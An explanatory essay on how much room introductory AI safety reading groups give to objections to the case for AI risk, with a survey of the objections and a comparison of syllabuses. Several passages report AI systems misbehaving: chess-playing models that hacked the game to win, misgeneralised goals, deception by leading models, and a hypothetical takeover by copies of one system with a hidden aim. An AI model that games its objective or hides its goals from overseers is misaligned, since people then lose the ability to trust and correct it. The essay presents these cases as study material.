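# Including objections and counterarguments in introductory AI safety reading groups

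## What introductory AI safety reading groups are and why their reading lists are disputed

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Many people enter the field through an introductory course, which organisers may also call a fellowship or a reading group. Participants work through a set list of materials and discuss them in small groups led by a facilitator, who is often a student or a recent participant. The readings set out the case for concern, which is the argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that people should work now to prevent it. Organisers, participants and critics disagree about how much room the list should give to objections, which are reasons to reject or weaken a premise of that argument, or to doubt that it should change anyone's choice of career.

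### How a course runs

BlueDot Impact, a non-profit with a staff of 20, runs free online courses that more than 10,000 people have taken, according to its *About us*. Most start with *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. For each of the five units, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then two hours on a video call with about eight others. They can take one unit a week or finish all five in five days. The units move from the race to build AGI, through what drives AI progress and how AI could do harm, to strategies for managing the transition. The material on strategies now includes a part on objections. In the last unit, "Start Contributing", participants choose a focus and make a plan.

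BlueDot turns away more than half of its applicants and looks for people who are already applying for roles, building things or writing, according to *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?* (Ang, 2026). Ang directs anyone who has not yet thought seriously about the risks to a two-hour self-paced course first. Recent groups have included lawyers, teachers, engineers and community organisers.

University fellowships recruit more widely. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group, runs an eight-week fellowship. According to MAIA's *Get Involved*, each section in autumn 2026 has about ten fellows and two facilitators, and meets weekly in the group's office, with dinner. Anyone may apply, though MIT students have preference, and organisers set no work between meetings. The topics resemble BlueDot's, with more technical detail. MAIA's summer curriculum, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), begins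 with machine learning and forecasts of AI progress, spends several weeks on how AI systems go wrong and on research that might prevent it, and finishes with governance and careers.

Other universities vary the pattern a little. According to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, Harvard's group meets for two hours a week and in past semesters accepted about half of more than 100 applicants. Georgia Tech's organisers report in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that they received over 160 applications in 2024–25 and ran 16 groups of six to eight students. Those groups met for ninety minutes a week, and after six weeks, or nine hours of discussion, the students could apply to join research projects.

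Much of a facilitator's job is ordinary chairing. In *How I facilitate*, Strahle (2026) describes a routine that starts two days before each session with a reminder to prepare. During the call he keeps time, checks on the breakout rooms, and raises a hand when somebody has talked for more than a minute or two. He asks people who have not done the reading to move to another session. He also writes his own answers to the exercises beforehand as a benchmark for challenging what participants say. Because the facilitator supplies the benchmark and decides which doubts get more time, two groups with the same reading list can hear quite different amounts of disagreement.

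Facilitators vary considerably in how much they know. BlueDot promises an AI safety expert in every group, while Harvard and MIT use members with research experience. But BlueDot Impact (2026) also lets anyone run the curriculum independently, and some do so with little background. In August 2026, an organiser with a non-technical background announced two online groups that would cover one unit a day in one-hour sessions (Dillan, *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*). What BlueDot includes in its reading list or leaves out therefore also affects groups it doesn't run.

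### The case for concern in five premises

Courses build the argument in different ways. The version below closely follows *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an article by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, but makes the step to the reader's own career explicit.

1. People will probably build AI systems that outperform humans at most intellectual work and that pursue long-term goals.
2. Developers do not know how to give such systems the goals they intend, and a system with other goals would have reason to seek power over people.
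3. Systems like this could succeed in disempowering humanity, and that would be a permanent catastrophe.
4. People may build and use them anyway, without adequate safeguards.
5. Extra work now can reduce the danger, and few people are doing it, so you should consider working on it.

The argument for Premise 1 is mostly economic. A system that can carry out a weeks-long project is worth far more than one that can only answer questions, and long projects require making plans and sticking to them.

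Premise 2 has two halves, and a reader can accept one without the other. The claim about developers rests on the fact that they train modern AI systems rather than programming their behaviour line by line. Training can go wrong when a system satisfies only the letter of an instruction. Some models, told to win at chess, hacked the game to declare checkmate. Training can also go wrong when a system learns a goal that happened to coincide with the intended one. One AI learned to win a simple video-game race in which there was always a coin along the way. When researchers moved the coin off the shortest route, the AI went after it and sometimes lost. The claim about power is more abstract. A system can reach almost any long-term goal more easily if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and has more resources, so very different goals could lead to the same conflict with the people in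 charge.

For premise 3, 80,000 Hours describes several routes, including one in which companies run hundreds of millions of copies of a single capable system, all with the same hidden aim, and come to depend on them economically. Premise 4 addresses the objection that nobody would be foolish enough to let this happen. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith's earlier version of the argument, proposes that safe systems may be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. Competition between companies and between countries adds to the pressure to use the unsafe ones.

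Carlsmith used six premises, all about the period up to 2070, and gave each a rough probability. His method shows why it helps to number the premises. They form a chain, so their probabilities multiply, and an objection can matter a great deal without refuting any of them. Someone who gives each of premises 1 to 4 an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should put the chance of the catastrophe at about 41%. At 50% each, the figure falls to about 6%.

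Whether someone accepts premise 5 doesn't depend only on how likely they think the danger is. Someone who puts it at 6% may still accept the premise because the loss would be so large, while someone who puts it at 90% may reject the premise because the problem looks hopeless or because they could do more good elsewhere. The courses also cover dangers outside this chain of premises. AGI Strategy has parts on authoritarianism and biological misuse, and MAIA's fellows read about cyberwarfare. A participant who rejects premise 2 might still accept a version of premise 5 because of those dangers.

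### From effective altruism fellowships to the courses of 2026

The format came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. EA student groups had long used an introductory reading programme to recruit members. A 2022 guide for organisers, *AI safety university groups*, reported that about 50 groups had done so and recommended the same method for building a community around AI safety.

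The AI version dates from January 2021, when Richard Ngo, later a governance researcher at OpenAI, wrote a curriculum known as AGI Safety Fundamentals. Each week, participants read for two and a half hours and then met for ninety minutes in groups of four to six. Students at Cambridge were also running reading groups that year. According to BlueDot Impact, they wanted to work on AI safety but could find no courses and few people to talk to. Nine university groups ran Ngo's programme in one semester of 2022. The guide counted 16 groups with substantial AI safety activities around that time and about 30 by November.

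Some students then set up groups separate from EA. The guide gave the practical reason that "effective altruism" sounds unrelated to computers to an ordinary computer science student. It also suggested leaving "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of publicity to look more mainstream. Harvard's separate group began in spring 2022, and a year later The Harvard Crimson reported that it had 35 members and a fellowship of roughly 50 other students.

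Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in EA, paid many of the student organisers. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) described the plan behind this funding as a pipeline that would carry young people into leading AI companies to press for change from inside. The organisations that now do this work describe it in similar terms. In 2025 Open Philanthropy passed the funding of student organisers to Kairos, a non-profit that supports such groups, according to Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. Kairos (2026) has since raised $50 million for two years' work and says that it supports more than 100 organisers a semester, up from 15. Only 37 of the top 100 US universities have a group, by the count in AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups*, so there is room for more growth.

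The Cambridge organisers founded BlueDot Impact in 2022, which taught 400 people in its first AI safety course and trained 3,500 in 2024. At the end of that year OpenAI announced o3, whose test results surprised even specialists, and BlueDot's staff decided that their courses were too narrow. They interviewed more than 50 experts and planned a new set of courses, including AGI Strategy. BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* (2025) attributes the redesign to the need for "an entire defensive workforce".

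### Two aims in one course

Organisers have always wanted both to teach people to judge the case for concern and to supply the field with workers. When BlueDot Impact announced itself in 2022, it offered participants the chance to "engage deeply and critically with the literature". Its stated purpose, which combined both aims, was to increase the number of people working on pressing problems "in an informed way".

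By 2026 the workforce aim had become more prominent. BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* gives the mission as to "build the workforce that protects humanity", and its *Startup studio* sets a target of 100,000 people working full-time on AI safety by 2030, compared with roughly 2,000 when it was written. Ang says that the course prepares people to make "informed decisions about how to contribute", which leaves out the decision whether to contribute, and she tells applicants to ask themselves if they will act on the course within six months. BlueDot has kept the other aim too, telling participants that they will leave with an opinion on which threats matter and will meet people who can "pressure-test your thinking".

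Student groups show the same mixture in different proportions. AI Safety USC, at the University of Southern California, wants participants to form their own views "as opposed to deferring to the views of others", and also offers resources for pursuing the field further. AI Safety UCI, at UC Irvine, describes its programme as a "first step in exploring a career" in technical research. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative calls university groups "among the most reliable producers of AI safety talent".

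If the case for concern is strong, these aims are mostly compatible, because people who judge it well will tend to accept it, and some of them will want to help. The aims conflict when a participant studies the argument, finds premise 2 weak and returns to chemistry. A teacher can count this as a success, but a recruiter has lost a researcher and used one of very few sessions on the material that caused the loss. Reading lists are disputed because every objection on them serves the first aim and may hinder the second. The conflict is only partial, because a research field also needs people who notice bad arguments.

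Organisers tend to publish results about recruitment. Kairos has identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, and BlueDot lists its alumni's employers. Neither measure includes people who had good reasons for rejecting the case. Yet these people and those who drift away may together be most of the audience. At Georgia Tech, fewer than a fifth of fellows become engaged members of the group. For the rest, the course's main lasting effect is probably on what they believe about AI.

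The minority who do join can make large changes to their lives quickly. Kairos reports that its most promising participants now start having an impact within about five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it once expected, and that more people are dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to do so. Organisers of these courses are giving advice that some people give up a lot to follow, whether or not the organisers think of it as advice.

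The main positions on what the reading list should contain are these:

- A one-sided course, whose required readings and discussions present only the case for concern, misleads people about how strong that case is.
- People who may change careers because of a course need to hear the best reasons against doing so before they choose.
- A course has so few hours that it should spend them on the case for concern and leave objections to optional reading or later study.
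- Equal space for objections would create a false balance, making the evidence or expert opinion look more evenly divided than it is.
- Objections sap the motivation of people whom the field urgently needs.
- Participants who have met the objections and worked through the replies will hold their views more firmly and reason better about them.
- Groups should spend less time on discussion of any kind and more on projects and skills, as *AI safety groups should imitate career development clubs* proposes.

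## Kinds of objection and how good they are

The better the objections are, the more a one-sided course leaves out. The five premises offer a simple way to sort objections, which matters because an answer to one kind often doesn't answer another. For example, showing that AI is advancing quickly doesn't answer the objection that it won't have dangerous goals.

| Objection | Premises it denies | What would help to settle it |
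|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is far off, or will spread slowly | 1, and the speed that many versions of 3 and 4 assume | Trends in what AI can do and how much people use it |
| It will not have dangerous goals | 2 | Research on what goals training produces |
| People will control it or align it easily | 2, 3 and 4 | Tests of alignment and control on more and more capable systems |
| Other problems matter more | 5 | Comparison with other causes, and moral judgement |
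| Safety work does not help, or does harm | 5 | The record of what safety work has changed so far |

The economist Robin Hanson has made objections of the last two kinds. He argues for waiting because money invested in the meantime doubles about every 15 years, and because warnings will become clearer as dangerous AI approaches. He also thinks people who warn too early teach the public to ignore warnings.

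Other classifications group the objections differently. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* has five groups: superintelligence will not happen, it will not be able to take over, it will not want to, people will solve the problem in time, or a takeover would be a good thing. The last rejects the value judgement in premise 3. None of these groups covers people who accept the danger but doubt that a career in AI safety is the right response, and organisers of a course that encourages career changes should expect to meet some of them. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) includes such doubts among more than 30 objections.

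Objectors also differ in what they want their listeners to conclude. A sceptic thinks the argument fails. An optimist thinks the problem is real but that people will probably solve it, which may be a reason to join in. A critic of the field objects to its methods, priorities or politics, and could be right about all of them even if every premise were true. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace current debates about AI to the science fiction of the 1990s and call its continuing influence a scandal. Their history doesn't make any premise less likely, since an idea that first appeared in a novel may still be correct, but it gives readers a reason to ask whether some arguments spread because they make good stories.

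### Slow diffusion and control from outside

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor wrote the best-known recent objection, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which they regard as transformative. They expect AI to keep becoming more capable, but they deny that capability quickly turns into power over the world. Their essay therefore mainly challenges premises 3 and 4, although it sounds like an attack on premise 1.

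"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of a method from the development of products, the decision to use them, and their spread through society. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. A survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Safety is a major reason. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. Its training data had included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which isn't known when a prediction would be useful. Change takes time even outside dangerous settings. Factories needed nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. And although 40% of US adults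 used generative AI in August 2024, this took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about misalignment. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of something important. They treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, and they would put the main defences outside the model, including audits, monitoring, restricted access, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a threshold. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. The 2% chance that a particular asteroid would hit the Earth was speculative in this sense, because further measurements resolved it, but the chance of a nuclear war in the next decade is not.

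"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that some safety policies would do harm. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, the same policy concentrates power and takes useful tools away from defenders.

The fullest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. They think Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest will set the pace. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals' approval, and add that AI companies start using their own latest models immediately. They compare controlling AI through outside defences to ordinary cybersecurity, which stops petty criminals but not a determined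 intelligence agency. Organisations that face such opponents have to care whether their own agents are loyal, which is the counterpart of alignment. They also reject the category of speculative risk, because skilled forecasters have disagreed about the danger of nuclear war by a factor of ten.

These replies are not equally strong. The figure for doctors is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, because a doctor who consults a chatbot once a month counts as a user, and they had already distinguished use from intensity of use. The point about AI companies is much stronger. If automated research inside a company produced a system that its staff could not control, slow adoption in hospitals would not protect anyone. Even the claim that misalignment is speculative leaves much of premise 5 intact, because if research can show whether a risk is zero, that is a reason to do the research.

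The two camps agree on a good deal, as they explained in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Both say that alignment is unsolved and deserves investment, and that if anyone built and deployed strong AGI (AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans) within a decade, the result would not be normal. They disagree about how such a system could be built. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can build one in the lab, because it would need a long period of feedback from the real world.

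Their position has since become more conditional. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated the thesis as a claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and said that this held even if AI began to improve itself. Ten months later, Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) said that the framework was correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that makes AI better. He isn't very worried about that possibility, but the AI Futures Project bases its forecast on it, so the exception covers most of what the two sides disagree about.

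### Gaps in the argument about goals and power

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) reduces the case for existential risk from AI to three claims: superhuman AI systems will be goal-directed, their goals will be bad, and they will be able to overpower humanity. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, lists the gaps she sees in each claim. For each gap, she describes how the world might look if it mattered, which makes her objections easier to test than most.

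On goals, Grace points out that the danger comes from maximisers, systems that always do whatever best serves their goal and so have a reason to control everything. A system can reliably bring about a result without being a maximiser. She imagines a machine that tidies a house well by following an enormous number of "if X, then Y" rules. It never searches for new ways to tidy, and none of its rules would lead it to improve itself. Many systems lie between a thermostat and a perfect maximiser. If maximisers are as hard to use safely as the case for concern implies, customers have a reason to buy something less extreme, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

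Grace's argument about values responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, who held that human value is fragile. If one component were left out, such as our dislike of boredom, the best future by the remaining standards might be a single perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile too, since a face without a nose looks wrong, but image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. People make that kind of mistake when they draw from memory. A system that learns from a lot of data makes smaller errors, which may be tolerable because people's values differ anyway.

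On power, she compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who struggles to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the world. Bob owes his advantage to a society that has stored up knowledge and learned to coordinate. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive. We should therefore not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than a person to outdo a whole society.

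*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) goes through her points one by one and contends that existing work already deals with the gaps or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. This is plausible for her point about power, because Grace accepts that an entity on the scale of a society could achieve what a society does, and the 80,000 Hours scenario of hundreds of millions of copies of one system describes such an entity. She also guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating.

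The comparison with faces is harder to answer. Grace herself gives the main exception, which is that training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the goals its trainers want. An image generator has nothing to gain by pretending. The dispute then becomes how likely training is to produce such a system, and a reader who thought premise 2 was obvious should now be less sure of it. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's counterarguments* rates all three claims as likely, but says that a change of mind about any of them would change the overall assessment of the risk.

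### The case that alignment is easy

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), the machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue directly for optimism. They point out that most children grow up to be reasonably decent even though parents and teachers can influence their brains only from outside, while developers can read and change every number inside an AI model, train it directly towards the behaviour they want, and test it as often as they like. They add that a model should learn human values early, because values are simple compared with advanced skills and appear everywhere in human writing.

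Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave some related reasons in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a face or flying a helicopter, yet machines learn to do both, so he thought it isn't obvious why they couldn't learn human preferences too. He also argued that although most possible goals would be dangerous, it doesn't follow that AI will probably have dangerous ones. Most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows have at least one open, but engineers still build planes with the windows closed. He added that if AI improves gradually, people should see small failures before catastrophic ones.

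There are good answers to parts of this objection. People can read every number in a model without knowing what those numbers will make it do. A model can also learn what people value without caring about it, as a con artist does. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are fairly relaxed about AI risk, acknowledge in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that leading models have already shown some deception. In a joint statement, they and the *AI 2027* team say they expect AI systems to remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that evaluations do not detect.

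These answers do not refute the optimists' strongest point. Developers do have far more access to an AI system than anyone has to another person, and this should help a great deal with systems that cannot yet recognise and outwit a test. The implications for premise 5 are less clear. If alignment is fairly easy, a newcomer's work on it is more likely to succeed, but companies may also do that work without the newcomer, for commercial reasons.

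### What sceptics in effective altruism say

The doubts participants bring to a discussion are usually less polished than these essays. In 2022 a member of the EA movement who had studied AI safety for about 150 hours interviewed 22 others who thought that the risk was small or that EA gave it too much attention. The interviewer recruited them through Reddit, Facebook and Slack groups by inviting people who believed concerns about AI were overblown. The interviewer wanted to collect as many different arguments as possible, so the write-up consists mostly of lightly edited quotations. It gives no counts, so it can't show which reasons were most common.

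Many of the reasons concerned premise 1. Several people thought machine learning only captures statistical patterns and that some unknown ingredient of intelligence is still missing. Others pointed to the physical limits of computer chips and their power needs, or doubted that an AI could rapidly improve itself while depending on people for money and hardware. On premises 2 and 3, interviewees expected AI to absorb some morality from human writing, or thought a system without a body could not do much damage.

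The objections to premise 5 varied. One person said the field already had enough brilliant people. Another compared the argument to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss is used to justify almost any demand. A third had seen no evidence that AGI was possible, but did see people starving.

The interviewer judged some of these arguments to be well reasoned and thought published work had convincingly refuted others, though the people making them had not read it. The interviewer's own view hardly changed. The interviewer had hoped to report separately on whether people thought the risk was real and whether they thought it deserved more resources, but gave up because people kept returning to the first question while answering the second. Facilitators can expect the same confusion between premises 1 to 4 and premise 5.

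### Whether good criticism exists

Some people in AI safety say they would happily assign good criticism if they could find it. Lempel and colleagues' introduction to the Garfinkel interview gives this some support. They wrote that very few sceptical experts had fully engaged with the classic arguments and set out their disagreements point by point, so Garfinkel had probably scrutinised the arguments as carefully as almost anyone. Three years later, in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the scientist Michael Nielsen was surprised to find no work of comparable depth arguing that the risks are of ordinary kinds that humanity knows how to handle. He instead recommended three short pieces, including Grace's list.

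The shortage was probably real, but it does not show that the case for concern was sound. Garfinkel and Grace both took the risk seriously, and they found many weaknesses in the case when they looked for them. A lack of weaknesses is therefore unlikely to explain why outside critics stayed silent.

Incentives better explain the lack of published criticism. A researcher who believes that AI catastrophe is a fantasy has little reason to spend years on it, and a book arguing that no catastrophe is coming is hard to sell. People who accept the case for concern can get funding to develop it. The case was also difficult to criticize. According to Lempel and colleagues, the classic version rested largely on one book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and on Yudkowsky's essays, while Garfinkel said that much of the newer version consisted of a few recent blog posts.

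It also matters which critics people read. Hanson had debated Yudkowsky at length about how suddenly AI might take off, and the engineer Eric Drexler had written a long report presenting an alternative picture of advanced AI. Both are on the reading list that accompanies the interview, so their criticism was known, although Drexler in particular wrote for specialists. Some insiders also explain critics away. Yampolskiy sorts sceptics into groups such as non-experts, "wrong experts" and people ignorant of the literature, compares them with climate-change deniers, and points out that AI researchers have a financial interest in denying the danger. That interest is real, but safety researchers also want funding, as the *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* notes. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would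 like it to be true, but neither financial interest nor wishful thinking helps a reader decide whether an argument is good.

The claim is much less true now than it was in 2020. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book, and The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) introduced the essay to a general audience as "extremely influential". In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced STABL, a non-profit that will study what slows AI's effects on society and how institutions should adapt. They still complain of a "sparsity of thinking" among people who take both AI's potential and these bottlenecks seriously. An organiser in 2026 can therefore find serious criticism of premises 3 and 4 quite easily, though perhaps not a lot of it.

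It also matters whether the writer believes the objection. Grace says she might think a given gap can probably be filled but not know what goes in it. Garfinkel held his doubts sincerely while supporting the growth of the field. Narayanan and Kapoor believe their objections and have built a research programme on them. A devil's advocate can find a faulty step as well as anyone, and may know the literature better. But insiders tend to keep the original framework and test its parts, while Narayanan and Kapoor deny that intelligence is the right thing to measure. Someone who holds a view has also had to decide which replies to reject and what to do instead. Experiments comparing sincere with role-played dissent are evidence about how to teach these objections, and surveys of experts are evidence about how common they are, but neither shows which ones are correct.

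### How objections age

Objections based on what AI cannot do may soon become outdated. One of the 22 interviewees said that a computer faced with a complex question could only repeat some expert's answer, and Yampolskiy lists the objection that AI can't generate novel plans. In November 2026, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month. This statement about the limits of efficient computation had been open since the late 1970s, so the systems had no expert's answer to repeat. A course that still presents the objection in its 2022 form makes the opposing case look weaker than it is.

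The same result casts doubt on a forecast that both camps made only a year earlier. In their joint statement, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The forecast could still hold for subjects that depend on experiments, since a proof needs no laboratory.

Grace's descriptions let a reader check her objections individually. In one, demand is mostly for systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything. Companies now compete to sell agents, so that description no longer fits. In another, AI systems make plans and pursue goals without wanting to control everything. The spread of agents and the new proofs are both compatible with that description.

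Narayanan and Kapoor's claims are harder to check. They had already said that AI would soon match experts on most existing benchmarks and that this would reveal little about real work. Kapoor and colleagues report that in their organisation's first tests of agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. They see a growing gap between such work and tasks with easily verified answers. Mathematical proof is about as verifiable as a task can be, so success there doesn't contradict them. Still, critics who can always point to some other task need to say in advance what would change their minds. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan once said he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. OpenAI and Meta now offer assistants of this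 kind, as Fortune reported in December 2026, and the argument has shifted to how reliably they work.

Most of the other objections do not depend on AI being incapable. A proof of VP ≠ VNP is no evidence about what goals training produces, how fast institutions will change, whether outside controls would hold, or whether a particular student would do more good in global health. Hanson's advice to wait, however, rested on the assumptions that dangerous AI was a long way off and that clearer warnings would come, so it loses force as AI becomes more capable, even if he was right when he gave it.

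## What counts as including an objection, and what syllabuses do

An organiser who has found good objections still has to decide how to include them. An organiser can truthfully say that a course includes "AI as Normal Technology" whether the paper is a link at the bottom of a list or the subject of an evening's session.

### A scale of inclusion

The scale below runs from nothing to the most that a course can do with an objection.

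- Absent: neither the readings nor the planned discussions mention it.
- Optional reading: organisers list it, but participants can finish the course without opening it.
- Required reading: organisers expect everyone to have read it.
- Discussed in session: the group spends planned time on it.
- Answered or conceded: somebody gives the best available reply, and the group decides whether the reply works. If it doesn't, they say which premise is now weaker.
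- Allowed to change what comes next: the facilitator alters later sessions because of how the discussion went.

Grace, for example, compares human values to human faces, which image generators learn well from examples. *Threat 1*, part of an online law casebook, lists her essay as recommended, so the comparison is optional for its readers. If a course required the essay, everyone would at least know that somebody had challenged premise 2. Participants could discuss whether an image generator is a fair comparison. To answer the objection, someone would have to suggest that an AI system might only pretend to have the right values, and the group would have to judge how likely that is. If they couldn't settle that, the facilitator might spend the next session on the evidence about deception instead of assuming it.

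The scale applies to one objection at a time. A course may deal thoroughly with the objection that powerful AI is far off and never mention that a participant might do more good in global health. An objection can also skip a step, as when a participant raises a doubt that isn't in the readings and the group discusses it for half an hour. Not every objection deserves the full treatment. A minute or two is enough to deal with the claim that AI only repeats experts' answers, but not with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control from outside.

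A course is one-sided if no objection appears in its required reading or planned discussion, even if it lists 40 optional critiques. Token inclusion means listing or mentioning an objection without letting it affect the discussion or what is taught next. An optional link is usually token, and so is a required essay that nobody brings up in the session. A course can therefore fall outside the definition of one-sided even though all of its objections are token.

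### A critique in the last week

Suppose a course requires one serious critique but assigns it in the final week, after the career advice. The course isn't one-sided, because everyone has to read the critique. The critique comes too late to change what is taught, but calling it token would be unfair if the group argues about it for an hour and some people leave less convinced than they arrived. By then, though, participants have already made their plans, and neither definition accounts for that. We also need to ask whether an objection comes before the decision it bears on. Organisers could fix much of the problem in this example by swapping the two halves of the last session, which would take no extra time.

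A course at Columbia University came close to this case. The student group CAIAC runs an eight-week reading group that meets for two hours a week, with a meal and no work between meetings, according to its *Technical Fellowship*. In the last week of the autumn 2025 course, participants read "AI as Normal Technology" alongside a guide to careers in alignment. One participant published notes on the readings, *CAIAC Papers Week 8*, which put the critique first.

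In the notes, the participant replies that slow adoption doesn't help if the first AGI is misaligned, that AI in a safety-critical job has to be reliable nearly all the time while an attempted takeover only has to succeed once, and that nuclear power and quantum computing had no potential to improve themselves. The participant nevertheless calls it "genuinely uncertain" whether past technologies or current trends are the better guide to the speed of progress, and concludes that people should prepare for both short and long timelines. The participant took the essay seriously and it had some effect, so its inclusion was not token.

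However, the notes describe a different objection from the one Narayanan and Kapoor made. They present the essay as a forecast that shortages of data and the difficulty of making AI reliable may keep it well below AGI for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor were actually disputing the inference from AI's capability to its power, and the notes omit their case for controlling AI from outside the model. The participant had spent seven weeks on a course whose third week, in the notes' summary, "showed we're running out of time", and may have read the essay mainly as a reply to that. Even when everyone does a required reading, they can come away with a weaker version of the objection. Discussion could correct this, but we don't know what the Columbia group said.

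### What seven syllabuses assign

Some readings look like objections to the case for concern but aren't. Week 7 of the *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), which is for an introductory fellowship, has an item called "Change my mind", but it is about an unauthorised experiment on a Reddit forum where people invite others to dispute their opinions. The further readings include criticism of particular research methods, such as a paper on an "interpretability illusion", but a reader who accepts that criticism will probably conclude that alignment is harder than it looked.

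Optimism about AI's benefits isn't necessarily an objection either. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, "The Promise of AI", gives 80 minutes to readings such as "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay by Anthropic's chief executive about what AI could do for health and prosperity. Someone could agree with the essay and still accept all five premises. Disputes about policy come closer to being objections. BlueDot's course on AI governance has a unit on contested questions, including whether anyone should ever slow the development of the most advanced AI. *Unit 3* of that course contains an exercise called "Argue it out (with yourself)". These questions are mostly about how to respond to the danger, although someone who doubts the danger will answer some of them differently.

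The table leaves out all of these near misses. Its last two rows are university-taught courses, included for contrast. One is CS 2881R, a graduate computer science course at Harvard. Three of its students, Jay, Natalia and Atticus, described its first week in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*. The other course covers the political economy of AI and is for master's students in international policy.

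| Course | Date | Objections assigned | Where | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, AGI Strategy | Late 2026 | A part called "Examining the objections"; the outline names no particular one | Unit 4 of 5, before careers | Yes |
| MAIA, AI Safety Fundamentals | Summer 2026 | Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky about sudden take-off | Week 1 of 8 | No |
| Columbia reading group (*CAIAC Papers Week 8*) | Autumn 2025 | "AI as Normal Technology" | Week 8 of 8, with careers | Yes |
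| *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* | Spring 2025 | None | – | – |
| AI Safety USC, introductory track | Undated | None named in the overview | – | – |
| Harvard CS 2881R (Jay and colleagues) | Autumn 2025 | "AI as Normal Technology" | Week 1 of 13 | Yes |
| Political economy of AI | Draft for autumn 2025 | "AI as Normal Technology"; AI as a cultural and social technology; why transformative AI is hard to achieve | Weeks 1 and 2 of 14 | Yes |

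BlueDot's entry is the most encouraging of the introductory courses, but it is new. An outline from earlier in 2026, in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, has two hours and 45 minutes on choosing a focus, studying it and making a plan, but no part on objections. The opening unit did include some criticism. One of its main readings was an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, who looks for a "dynamist vision" for safe AI and worries that many safety proposals rely on central control. That criticism concerns the field's remedies and does not address premises 1 to 4.

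In the current outline, participants examine the objections late in Unit 4, then complete a part called "Your assessment of the situation", and then turn to their own contribution. This order is sensible because people need to hear an argument before they can judge objections to it, and at this point they have not yet made a plan. If they use the assessment to decide whether they believe the case, and not just which danger worries them most, the objections could affect what they do next. The audience may limit this effect, since BlueDot Impact describes the intended participant as someone who already doubts that the companies building AGI have a serious plan and wants "to change that", and it advertises the course as a launchpad for a career in AI safety.

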